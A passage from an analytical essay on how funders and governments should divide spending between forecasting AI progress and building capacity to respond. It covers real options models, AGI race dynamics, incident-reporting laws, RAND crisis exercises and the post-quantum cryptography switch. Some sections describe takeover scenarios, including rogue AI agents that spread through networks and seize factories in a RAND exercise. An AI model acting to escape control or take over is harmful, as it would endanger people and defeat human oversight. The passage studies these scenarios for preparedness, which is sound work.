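In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, the venture investor Tewari (2026) analyses the same choice for businesses adopting AI. The firm in the model can deploy AI fully, run a pilot or wait. Full deployment earns money immediately, but a system built around today's models captures only part of any later improvement. A pilot earns nothing directly, but the firm learns how to prepare its data, train its staff and check the AI's work, and it can use those skills if it deploys later.

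In this model, a pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of those skills exceeds the pilot's cost, so uncertainty alone doesn't justify one. Faster AI progress makes AI more valuable, but it can also make it sensible to delay full deployment if the system installed today would miss most of the improvement. It could make sense to delay a safeguard designed around one company's current model for the same reason. But Tewari leaves out competition between firms, which would often make waiting more expensive.

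### The investment threshold

The widget price changes only once, but in most investments news keeps arriving, so the firm has to decide how good the prospects must be before it stops waiting. The standard answer, which Dixit and Pindyck's textbook made widely known, is to invest once the project's value reaches

V* = I · β / (β − 1)

Here I is the irreversible cost. The value of the completed project, V, fluctuates randomly, and its volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes. The number β depends on σ, the interest rate r and the payout rate δ, which is the income the completed project would earn each year as a share of its value. The firm gives up this income while it waits.

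β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √([(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²)

Pindyck derives the threshold from the value of the option to invest, which has the form aV^β for some constant a. A 1% rise in the project's value therefore raises the option's value by about β%. Two conditions hold at the threshold:

- The option is worth exactly what the firm gets by using it, so aV*^β = V* − I.
- The option and the profit from investing rise at the same rate, so βaV*^(β−1) = 1. Otherwise the firm could do better by investing slightly earlier or later.

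Dividing the first equation by the second gives V*/β = V* − I, which rearranges to the formula for V*.

With interest and payout rates of 4% and volatility of 20%, σ² is 0.04 and β is 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2) = 2. The threshold is 2I, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost, long after the usual rule would have had it invest. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, also found that under ordinary assumptions it can be best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

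The threshold changes a great deal with the inputs. These figures all use an interest rate of 4%:

| Volatility | Payout rate | Value needed, as a multiple of cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 4% | 1.4 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0 |
| 30% | 4% | 2.8 |
| 40% | 4% | 3.7 |
| 20% | 8% | 1.4 |
| 20% | 20% | 1.1 |

For AI safety work, the payout rate corresponds to the share of the benefit lost with each year of delay. If a programme would lose a fifth of its value each year, the funder should start when the expected benefit is only slightly more than the cost. The "twice the cost" rule therefore suits only investments that lose little value by waiting.

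### What flexible flood defences are worth

Flood engineers have estimated the monetary value of flexibility. Woodward, Kapelan and Gouldby (2013), in *Adaptive flood risk management under climate change uncertainty using real options*, studied Thamesmead, a part of London beside the Thames with 79 flood defences. They used a search program to look for plans that reduced flood damage most for a given cost over 100 years, with decisions at the start and after 50 years.

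The program first designed rigid plans for a single forecast of sea-level rise. It then designed flexible plans, in which the second decision depends on how far the sea has risen. Woodward and colleagues tested both kinds on the same 1,000 simulated sea levels and compared two pairs of plans with similar costs:

| Pair | Net value of rigid plan | Net value of flexible plan | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
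| Cheaper plans | £47.0 million | £66.4 million | £19.3 million (41%) |
| More expensive plans | £75.2 million | £82.4 million | £7.2 million (10%) |

They report the gains as 29% and 9%, because they divide by the value of the flexible plan instead of the rigid one.

Under the cheaper flexible plan, engineers strengthen the foundations of two groups of defences now. After 50 years, they raise the defences if the sea has risen by more than 30 centimetres, and otherwise only maintain them. The rigid version of the plan includes the cost of maintenance throughout.

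Comparing two flexible plans is more useful for anyone building adaptive capacity. One plan widened the foundations at the start, while the other put off all such work until the sea level was known. Both prevented about £104 million of damage, but the first cost £1.9 million and the second cost £4.3 million. Doing nothing at the start kept the option open but made it much more expensive to use. An AI safety fund that holds cash without training anyone to spend it well could have the same problem.

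The study probably overstates what flexibility is worth. The program designed each rigid plan for one forecast, so part of the gain comes from considering many sea levels, which a planner could also do when designing a fixed wall. Woodward and colleagues also changed some of the data, so the results don't show Thamesmead's true flood risk.

Planners have also used the method for a flood plan and a coastal strategy in New Zealand, both adaptive pathways covering 100 years (*A novel illustration of real options analysis*). A Dutch river study, *Benefits and limitations of real options analysis* (2018), suggests, as a rule of thumb, planning for high river flows when a measure has large fixed costs and few alternatives, and for lower flows when it will be easy to add more later. By analogy, negotiators who will get only one chance at an AI treaty should write it for rapid progress, while a research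 team that can grow quickly could start small.

### Option value and AI laws

Rinehart (2025) argues in *The Value of Waiting*, a post for the American Enterprise Institute, that the widening gap between AI and the law, a common complaint, is often a reason to wait. A regulator has a real option, because it can act now or keep its authority in reserve until it knows more. If it writes new rules for every innovation, it risks regulating the wrong things.

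Rinehart adds that waiting would not leave AI unregulated. The US federal government already has more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, and officials can also use consumer protection law and product recalls. Rinehart acknowledges that waiting leaves companies unsure what rules to expect. Many would prefer a clear law, but a badly written one could leave everyone worse off.

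The main objection is that harm can be as irreversible as regulation. In Arrow and Fisher's work on the irreversible development of natural land, option value was a reason for restraint. Suppose an AI company wants to publish a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, and could never recall them. The model has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case publication is worth 50, and a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case publication is worth −200. The expected value of publishing now is 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 200 = 25.

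If the company waits a year, the benefit falls to 45. Waiting yields 40.5 if the company learns during the year whether the model is safe, and 20.5 if it does not. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the chance of learning this is above 22.5%. In this illustrative case, a law that requires a one-year delay preserves society's options. If the regulator waits to pass the law, the company can eliminate those options.

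Option value therefore favours delaying whichever action is harder to undo. Legislators can repeal a law, but companies will not recover what they spent complying with it, and those that benefit from the law may resist repeal. An expiry date would make a law easier to undo, but no comparable measure exists for published model weights.

Rinehart answers people who fear catastrophe by arguing that speculative risks are a matter for the federal government, and that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". The first point is about who should act, not when. The second holds only if detection leaves enough time to respond, and recent AI progress makes it doubtful that there would be enough time.

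Regulators also don't learn much just by waiting. They need companies to test their models and report what goes wrong, and companies may not do so unless the law makes them. A law that requires only testing and reporting is like a pilot project, because it costs relatively little and helps the regulator decide whether to go further. Rinehart's argument is persuasive against detailed rules for a technology that is still changing, but weak against laws of this kind.

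### When a rival can act first

Pindyck's widget firm can afford to wait because nobody else will build the factory in the meantime. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to deploy AGI, each of which fears that the other will go first. The model makes these assumptions:

- The first to deploy pays a cost I. If the AGI is safe, the leader gets most of its value V, and the follower gets a share S that is close to zero.
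- The chance that the AGI is safe, π, rises with the time spent on safety research. At any given moment it is the same for both rivals.
- If the AGI is unsafe, both rivals lose D, whichever of them deployed it.

The expected payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Each rival wants to deploy first once the leader's payoff exceeds the follower's. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs and cancels out. Rivals therefore deploy once V exceeds I / [(1 − 2S)π], regardless of the size of D.

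The leader expects to gain from deploying only if V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π], which is usually much higher. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". A rival in this region expects to lose by deploying, but deploys anyway because it expects to lose more if the other goes first. The table shows the thresholds for an illustrative case in which the cost is 10, the chance of safety is 80% and the follower gets nothing.

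| Threshold for V | Catastrophe costs each rival 100 | Catastrophe costs each rival 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rivals deploy | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Leader expects to gain | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| Both together expect to gain | 62.5 | 112.5 |

Doubling the cost of catastrophe does not change the rivals' behaviour, but it widens the range in which they deploy against their own interests. The race gets worse if each rival thinks it is more careful than the other. Suppose each puts its own chance of deploying safely at 80% and the other's at 70%. With a catastrophe cost of 100, the threshold for deploying falls from 12.5 to zero, so each would deploy even a commercially worthless AGI to stop the other from going first.

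Tan proposes two remedies. A regulator could require developers to post a deposit before deployment, which they would forfeit if they deployed without a safety certificate. To remove the suicide region completely, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of catastrophe to each rival. Tan accepts that this is impossible for a global disaster, but a smaller deposit would still help. The rivals could instead agree to share the gains. In the example with a catastrophe cost of 100, guaranteeing the follower 40% would raise the deployment threshold from 12.5 to 62.5, the level at which the two together expect to gain.

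Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by itself. It might convince both rivals that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but that added harm cancels out. An organisation that expects such a disaster to make governments cooperate should therefore have a liability law or a sharing agreement ready to propose when it happens.

The result depends on assuming that if one rival holds back, the other deploys immediately. If both held back, neither would suffer the catastrophe, and its severity would matter again. Tan defends the assumption as describing a race that has already begun. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* instead models the earlier decision about whether to race. According to Tan's summary, it finds that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being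 first. *The Selfish Moratorium*, which summarises a 2026 paper by Roussel and colleagues, likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to stop developing superintelligence. Whether fear of catastrophe restrains a country may therefore depend on whether it believes its rival would stop too.

Gries and Naudé (2022), in *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, consider a single developer that must decide how long to keep investing before it launches an AGI. They argue that AI's prospects change in sudden jumps. In 1973, for example, the Lighthill Report ended a wave of investment in Britain by concluding that AI had not delivered what its supporters promised, and from about 2006 advances in deep learning revived the field. Their model therefore replaces the smooth fluctuations of the standard formula with random jumps, both before and after the launch.

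The developer launches when the potential profit is high enough compared with what it has spent, and the threshold again contains the factor β / (β − 1). More frequent or larger shocks can hasten or delay the launch, depending partly on whether breakthroughs outweigh backlashes. A developer that expects breakthroughs to increase its profits after the launch has more reason to release an early version that may still be unsafe.

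Gries and Naudé conclude that AGI would take too long and cost too much for most private firms, leaving it to governments and very large companies such as Google or Alibaba. They put no actual costs into the model, so this is more a judgement than a calculation. It was partly right, since developing the most capable AI does take enormous sums, but OpenAI and Anthropic raised the money even though they were young companies when the paper appeared. Gries and Naudé also suggest that having few developers would make an arms race easier to avoid, but in Tan's model there are only two developers and they still race.

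### Where the pricing breaks down

A funder needs to know the project's volatility to use the threshold formula. An oil company can estimate volatility from decades of prices, but nobody has a price history for AI safety research. A programme worth 2.5 times its cost should start now if volatility is 20% and wait if it is 30%, and a funder cannot determine from data which figure is right.

AI safety also lacks a market price. In the widget example, the firm could offset the risk of its option by selling widgets it doesn't yet own, and the cost of doing so determines the option's value. This works only if someone trades an asset whose price moves with the project's value. Shares in AI companies follow expected profits, which may rise while safety gets worse. If there is no suitable asset, as Pindyck acknowledges, analysts can't derive the correct discount rate from theory unless they make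 strong assumptions about people's attitudes to risk, so they have to choose a rate themselves.

The standard formula also assumes that the opportunity will still exist whenever the funder decides to take it. But a rival may deploy first, a government may lose interest in a treaty, or the researchers the funder hoped to hire may take other jobs. Suppose the opportunity has a 20% chance of disappearing each year, but a project already under way would keep its value. Then r + 0.2 replaces r in the 2r/σ² term of the formula for β. With the earlier rates of 4% and volatility of 20%, β rises from 2 to 4, and the threshold falls from 2 times the cost to 1.33 times.

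Kwakkel (2020) argues in *Is real options analysis fit for purpose in supporting climate adaptation planning* that real options analysis is unsuitable for climate adaptation, for reasons that mostly also apply to AI. An option's value depends on which plan without options the analyst compares it with, and the right comparison is usually unclear. In Thamesmead, flexibility was worth £19.3 million compared with one such plan and £7.2 million compared with the other. The sample fund's Flexible plan is worth 2.5 points more than Build but 13.5 points more than Sprint.

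Kwakkel also considers probabilities for the distant future meaningless, and objects that an average over many scenarios may not match the result in any of them. The objection to averages is less convincing, since people use an average to compare plans, not to predict what will happen. But averages are less reassuring for a decision that society makes only once, because good results elsewhere cannot make up for a bad one.

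*Technical Policy Briefing Notes*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), explains that real options analysis works best for large construction projects such as dykes and dams, and generally values capacity building only as a step towards some later investment. An analyst using it to choose between forecasting and adaptive capacity could therefore undervalue a team of AI experts who would be useful in many situations, including ones nobody thought to model. PIK suggests considering other methods, such as robust optimisation, when good probabilities are not available.

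A funder can use break-even figures without pricing the option exactly. For the safety programme that costs 50, waiting is better only if the chance of learning within the year whether the programme works is more than 30%. If the board members' estimates of that chance range from 5% to 25%, they can agree to start now without agreeing on a number. If their estimates range from 10% to 60%, they can look for a cheap pilot, or for a way to pay in instalments and stop early.

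## What the capacity to respond consists of and what it costs

An organisation that pays for adaptive capacity can judge what it is getting by dividing the capacity into parts and asking what each part does in a crisis, how to measure it and what it costs to maintain.

| Part | Use in a crisis | How to measure it | Main cost of holding it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unspent reserves | Pay for work nobody planned | Share that staff could spend well within a month | The good the money would have done meanwhile |
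| Staff who can move | Start work before new people arrive | Days until a team is working on a new problem | Spare time and broad training |
| Access to models and incident data | Shows what is happening | Delay between an event and the responder learning of it | Companies' time and the risk of leaks |
| Legal authority | Lets officials give orders at once | Share of planned actions that they could order today | Risk of misuse or mistaken orders |
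| Prepared plans | Save time on decisions | Whether someone who didn't write the plan can carry it out | Staff time to write and update them |
| Rehearsal | Exposes gaps in the other parts | Number of gaps found and then closed | Participants' time |

The parts depend on one another. Suppose a government would need 60 days to learn of a dangerous AI incident, then 20 days to obtain the power to act, then 90 days to hire engineers. Its response would begin after 170 days. A better plan that saved a week would barely shorten the delay, but already employing the engineers would cut it to 80 days. An organisation should therefore find its slowest step before deciding which part to fund.

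### Reserves, staff and plans

The size of a reserve matters less than how fast its owner can spend it well. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a six-month warning raised the funder's score because the funder could spend a tenth of its money in that time. A foundation whose board approves large grants twice a year might not be able to spend that much in six months unless the board had delegated the decision in advance.

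A reserve works like insurance. Compared with Build, the sample fund's Flexible plan scores 5 points less if AI arrives in the middle of the period and 20 less if it arrives late. Weighted by the fund's illustrative probabilities, these losses average 8 points. In return, the plan scores 35 points more if AI arrives early, an average gain of 10.5 points under the same weighting.

Staff who can move to a new problem are expensive because they need spare time. If ten engineers each cost $200,000 a year and keep a fifth of their time free, the spare time costs $400,000, although they can use it for training. A government needs to spend far more. Britain, for example, put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute.

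Some of these people need rare skills, even if AI does much of the work. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic used a Claude model in July 2026 to find better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. Cryptographer Matthew Green's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can run the code to check an attack that fully breaks a scheme. A result that only speeds up an attack is harder to check. A computer can verify the proof, but experts often have to confirm that the theorem means what it appears to mean. A government that had to judge such a finding within days would need those experts on call.

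The most laborious part of a plan is often listing what it applies to. US agencies preparing to replace their encryption have had to find out where they use it. According to the *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024) from OMB, the White House budget office, automated tools miss some of this encryption, so each agency also has to make a manual inventory every year, covering each piece of hardware and software. Agencies need this list to know what to replace when officials order a replacement.

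### Information and authority

Outsiders who respond to AI incidents depend on companies to tell them what happened. Legislators can build this part of adaptive capacity cheaply by requiring companies to report incidents, because the companies bear most of the cost. California requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 1, 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours.

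These deadlines are short even relative to the recent pace of AI progress. A capability that doubles every three months grows by about 2% in 72 hours and 12% in 15 days. It grows by almost 60% in two months, which is how long it took the Philadelphia police to hear about Claude's false tip.

But the deadlines start only when a company knows about an incident, so they don't speed up detection. California's definition also covers mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the false tip probably would not have counted. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. The companies covered have annual revenue above $500 million, so that is less than 0.2% of their revenue. A state also needs someone who can understand the reports and has the power to act on them.

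Authority can be missing even when everyone agrees on the goal. In November 2024, GAO, the US government's auditor, reported that no one was in charge of carrying out the US strategy for replacing vulnerable encryption. An executive order in June 2026 gave that responsibility to the budget office and the National Cyber Director, and required each agency to appoint someone to lead its own switch (House Republican Policy Committee, 2026). The government took 19 months after the audit to do this, although appointing a leader costs almost nothing compared with the switch itself.

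Emergency powers take little to maintain but can do a lot of damage when used. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, RAND researcher Brian Jackson (2026) gives the example of a data centre where one customer's AI is causing harm. If officials can only shut down the whole building, they will also stop every other customer's systems, some of which may be critical. Jackson therefore recommends that data centres develop ways to identify and isolate a single customer's AI. Officials would probably be quicker to use a power that did less damage.

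### RAND's rehearsals

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, which include the virus exercises described earlier, participants rehearse the US government's response to an AI crisis. The designers think the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the government to rely mainly on policy made in advance, so much of its policy will emerge during crises. RAND has reported on 20 runs: ten of the virus scenario, four of a cyberattack by AI and six of a race with China.

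Each exercise lasts two hours, involves 10 to 16 people and requires no preparation from them. In the cyberattack scenario, they play the senior officials who advise the president on national security. A facilitator briefs them on a crisis and they recommend a response. The crisis then develops, and they make another recommendation.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which participants first learn that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, investigators find that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories.

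Participants wanted above all to know who was responsible, because the possible answers called for incompatible responses. If China had attacked, they wanted to prevent it from also moving against Taiwan. If a rogue AI had attacked, they needed China's help to lock down networks before it spread further. They also looked for actions that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have taken over.

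They found many preparations missing:

- **Information:** a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly and trace its origin, and a list of which infrastructure to disconnect first.
- **Technical means:** a way to shut down selected systems without shutting down all of them, communications that a rogue AI could not compromise, and backups for finance, food and health care.
- **Relationships:** arrangements with the companies that own the systems, and a private channel to China for discussing rogue AI.
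- **Plans:** messages for the public, rules for fighting an AI, and a way to keep developing defensive AI during an attack.

Some gaps would be hard to close during a crisis. Participants noted that most AI experts work for private companies, so the government might have to borrow them. They disagreed about whether to ask the public to destroy dangerous machines, since people might destroy equipment needed for the response.

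*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports similar gaps in the race with China. In its scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and then a US company announces that it has reached AGI and asks for government support. Participants needed to judge whether such technical claims were true and wanted a framework for working with AI companies.

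Forecasts matter less in the cyberattack scenario than in the race with China. Smith and colleagues list seven issues on which decisions in the cyberattack depended, and AGI's arrival date is not among them, partly because the scenario is designed to start after the crisis has begun. In the race with China, recommendations depended on how much time participants thought they had. Those who expected whoever reached AGI first to gain a lasting advantage favoured faster and more aggressive action.

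The exercises are better at finding gaps than at ranking them. Participants named capabilities they wished they had, but nobody tested whether those capabilities would have helped. About two-thirds of the 50 people in the cyberattack runs were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, so the list may also reflect what researchers already thought was missing. Smith and colleagues suggest running the scenario again with some of the missing capabilities in place. Comparing the results would give a funder a rough idea of which capability to buy first.

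Rehearsal is probably the cheapest part of adaptive capacity, while closing the gaps it reveals is expensive. Participants in RAND's four runs of the cyberattack exercise gave about 100 hours in total, which would cost $20,000 at $200 an hour. RAND also had to pay people to design the scenario, run the exercises and analyse the notes.

### The case for resilience

Many AI policies are meant to control which AI systems people build and who can use them. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that such controls can only delay the spread of AI capabilities, because a capability that is expensive at first soon becomes cheap. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer", and thinks governments should use it to prepare.

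The buffer may be short. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A hospital can install updates and test its backups in a few months, but it probably can't replace all its old equipment in that time, so it has to start that work before the buffer begins.

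In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues describe three ways to respond to a harmful use of AI, which are to avoid it, defend against it or remedy its effects. Against AI-written scam emails, for instance, the police could deter the scammers, a filter could block the messages, and a bank could refund the victims. They argue that society becomes more resilient as it gets better at repeatedly identifying risks, choosing responses and carrying them out. They intend adaptation to complement controls on AI development.

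Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they expect the pace of human and organisational change to determine how soon its effects arrive. If so, institutions would often have time to adapt. That expectation is a forecast about speed, and people who expect AI to improve itself rapidly would reject it.

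Jackson makes the case to readers who care more about competition than safety. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems because nobody can foresee how small failures will combine. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents common. A country's gain from AI would then depend on how much benefit was left after subtracting the damage they caused.

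Jackson illustrates this with two countries, one of which gets advanced AI later but suffers 5% less damage from it each year. In some cases the latecomer overtakes the leader. How soon it does so depends on how large the damage is. If AI's benefits are worth 100 a year to each country, and neither benefits nor damage change over time, the catch-up times are:

| Leader's yearly damage | Time the latecomer needs to catch up, per year of head start |
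| --- | --- |
| 98 | 5 months |
| 50 | 20 years |
| 20 | 80 years |

Resilience can therefore determine who wins the race if damage cancels out nearly all the benefits, but a 5% advantage matters little if the damage is modest. The leader could also copy the latecomer's methods. Jackson accepts that managing risk matters less in the milder scenarios.

Many of Jackson's measures are cheap. A person who lets an AI agent manage their money can keep some in an account the agent can't reach. A company can limit how many orders an agent places per hour, so that a mistake doesn't turn one order into thousands. Infrastructure operators can keep manual controls, although these cost money to maintain and are less efficient. A company may hesitate to pay for protection if a careless supplier could still bring it down. Businesses faced the same problem after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Jackson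 suggests that companies cooperate or that governments take the lead.

RAND's AGI Rideout strategy applies resilience to relations between states. Inspired by developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. A country that could withstand a rival's lead would have less reason to rush or to attack first. Tan's model of two racing developers supports this reasoning, since the rivals in it deploy unsafe AGI because they would lose so much by coming second. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

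### Failures that allow no second attempt

Resilience helps people who survive a failure and can learn from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people would not get that chance with superintelligence. Engineers can test their safety methods only on AI too weak to take over the world, they say, so the first AI strong enough to do so will be the first real test. If the methods fail, nobody will be left to correct them.

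RAND's proposals mostly avoid this objection. Jackson's worst scenario excludes human extinction by definition. Frelinger and Mueller do not propose to slow AI development, so their strategy would not be enough if building superintelligence were itself the disaster.

Defenders of resilience can reply that even a superintelligent AI would have to act through computers, factories, laboratories and money. Securing these in advance would close some routes to a takeover and give people more time to notice an attempt. In RAND's cyberattack exercise, many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread as far as it had in the scenario, which suggests that this work has to start early. But RAND chose how far the AI had spread, so the participants' reaction is weak evidence about a real attack.

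Adaptive capacity includes the ability to stop before a disaster. An inspector who can examine a model during training and order a halt doesn't need a second attempt. This works only if the inspector recognises the danger in time, which Yudkowsky and Soares would doubt. Still, someone who shares their fears has good reason to support inspectors' access and legal authority, and much less reason to fund backup power and manual controls.

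Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan dispute the premise. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. If they are right, smaller failures will probably come first, and people will learn from them what to fix. An organisation therefore needs to judge how likely an unrecoverable failure is before it decides which parts of adaptive capacity to build, and it can't judge that from a more precise arrival date.

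### How a forecast about quantum computers paid for a defence against AI

In December 2026, a prepared alternative proved useful against a threat its builders had not expected. US officials announced on December 2 that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use, but that these did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

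The companies have not named the algorithms. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the government's guidance that they are most likely 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

Cryptographers had already spent years developing replacements, called post-quantum algorithms, which rely on different mathematics that a quantum computer should not be able to break. The US standards agency, NIST, called for candidates in 2016 and published its three main standards on August 13, 2024 (Mondaq, *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). The newly found weaknesses do not affect these standards, so Anthropic and OpenAI could bring forward their switch from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. If NIST had started only when AI found the weaknesses,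 and had taken just as long, the standards would have been ready in about 2034.

Forecasts of quantum computers justified almost all of this work. In 2024 GAO reported that some experts expected a machine able to break current encryption in 10 to 20 years. The same year, the Office of the National Cyber Director made a rough projection, published in OMB's report, that switching the US government's most important civilian systems to quantum-resistant encryption would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, or roughly $700 million a year. This excludes national security systems. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the government moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, again citing quantum computers.

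The forecast did not need to be precise. The mathematician Michele Mosca had expressed the reasoning as an inequality. Write x for the number of years that data must stay secret, y for the number of years the switch will take, and z for the number of years until someone can break the old encryption. An organisation is already too late if

x + y > z

The secrecy period counts because spies can record encrypted data now and decrypt it later. For an agency with x and y both equal to 10, the sum is 20, which left no time to spare even if the quantum computer arrived at the latest date in the experts' range. Narrowing that range would therefore not have changed the agency's decision.

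Comparing costs doesn't require a precise forecast either. If a rushed switch costs three times as much as a planned one, a government should start early whenever the chance of having to switch is above one in three, even ignoring the harm from broken encryption.

Forecasters correctly warned that the mathematics behind today's encryption might fail, but they wrongly expected quantum computers to be the cause. Justifying the new encryption standards didn't require a forecast of AI's progress, but without a forecast of the quantum threat there would have been little reason to spend years replacing encryption that worked. The case therefore supports broad forecasts of what might fail more than precise forecasts of when it will happen.

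Luck also played a part. If AI had found a serious flaw in the new standards instead of the old encryption, the government would have been spending billions of dollars to move to the weaker system. Days before the announcement, Anthropic had published research that slightly weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards. The research poses no practical threat, and NIST remains confident in the standards, but Otto reports that Anthropic is now "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. In July, Anthropic's researchers had significantly weakened HAWK, another algorithm designed to resist quantum computers.

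Green, quoted by Willison (2026), wrote that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", the study of how to break codes. His reason was that organisations are still choosing new algorithms, so AI can expose the weak ones before everyone depends on them.

The post-quantum encryption standards were finished before many of their users were ready to adopt them. Geller (2026), in *US government lagging in transition to post-quantum encryption, GAO finds*, reports that GAO found in October 2026 that US agencies were failing to prepare for the switch. Some old equipment can't run the new algorithms, and a computer that has switched may be unable to connect to one that hasn't. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, warns that a rushed switch will cost far more than a planned one and could take important systems out of service.

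Soghoian also criticises how little the government has told the public. Secrecy makes it harder for attackers to copy the discoveries, but it also leaves hospitals and banks to guess which systems to fix first. He cites a Reuters report that by December 6 the National Security Agency had stopped the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for any future work, including that the agency see the findings first. The halt shows how fast the government can act when it decides to, but it may also delay the discovery of other weaknesses. The two companies argued in their statement that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding them.

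Security officials now recommend "crypto-agility", the ability to replace any algorithm without rebuilding the system around it. This is more general than having one replacement ready, because it would also help if that replacement failed. To be able to do this, an organisation needs an inventory of its encryption, equipment it can update and staff who have practised the change. Chris Hickman, an executive at a company that sells such services, told Otto that operators of critical infrastructure would struggle most, because many lack the money and staff to respond as fast as the threat develops.

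## Dividing a budget, and when a forecast deserves a share

An organisation that can fund both forecasts and adaptive capacity should spend each dollar where it adds most to the expected result. The split is right when the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount, because moving money either way would then gain nothing. If the first dollar spent on forecasting would add less than another dollar spent on adaptive capacity, the organisation should buy no forecasts.

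This rule concerns the next dollar, not the total value of either activity. A funder can believe that early forecasts of AI progress were worth many times their cost and still be right to put the next million dollars into staff. The dispute over whether past spending on forecasting was wasted doesn't settle where the next grant should go.

An organisation that spends f on forecasts and a on adaptive capacity has an expected result V(f, a). To divide its budget, it has to compare ∂V/∂f with ∂V/∂a, the gains from spending slightly more on each. Both gains depend on what it has already bought. Forecasts and adaptive capacity are substitutes if having more of one lowers the value of the other, and complements if it raises that value. They can be either, depending largely on when the forecast arrives.

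### When preparation replaces a forecast

Suppose the sample fund can spend $1 million on training and rehearsals that raise all of Flexible's scores by 10%. Like the fund's other figures, these are illustrative. Flexible's expected score would rise by 5.35 points, from 53.5 to 58.85. The report on whether AI will arrive early costs the same. The table shows how many points the report is worth with and without the training.

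| Accuracy of the report | Worth without the training | Worth after the training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 2.45 | 0 |
| 80% | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 8.4 | 3.05 |
| 100% | 12.5 | 7.15 |

The training makes Flexible almost as good as the best plan for each date, so the fund loses less by not knowing the date. Flexible is now the best choice whether the 70% report reads "early" or "not early", so the fund should pay nothing for the report.

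The report can also substitute for the training. A fund with the 90% report always chooses Sprint or Build, so training that improves Flexible adds nothing to the 8.4 points gained from the report. A fund that can afford only one should buy the report if its forecast is right more than about 83% of the time, and the training otherwise. Nobody has shown that they can predict AI's arrival that reliably, so the training is the better purchase.

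The rule about the next dollar is harder to apply to forecasts because their value doesn't rise smoothly. After the training, a report is worth nothing until it is correct about 75% of the time. A fund that improved its forecasts in small steps, and stopped when a step brought no benefit, would give up before they became useful. It should compare whole purchases instead. Adaptive capacity can have thresholds too, since a regulator with half the engineers it needs to inspect a model may not be able to inspect it at all.

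### When a forecast makes preparation work

In *Decision Flexibility*, Chávez and Shachter (2013) define flexibility as the ability to do better when information arrives later. In their example, a host chooses where to hold a party. The garden is worth $100 in sun and nothing in rain, the porch $90 and $20, and the living room $40 and $50. With a 70% chance of sun, the garden is worth $70 on average and the porch $69.

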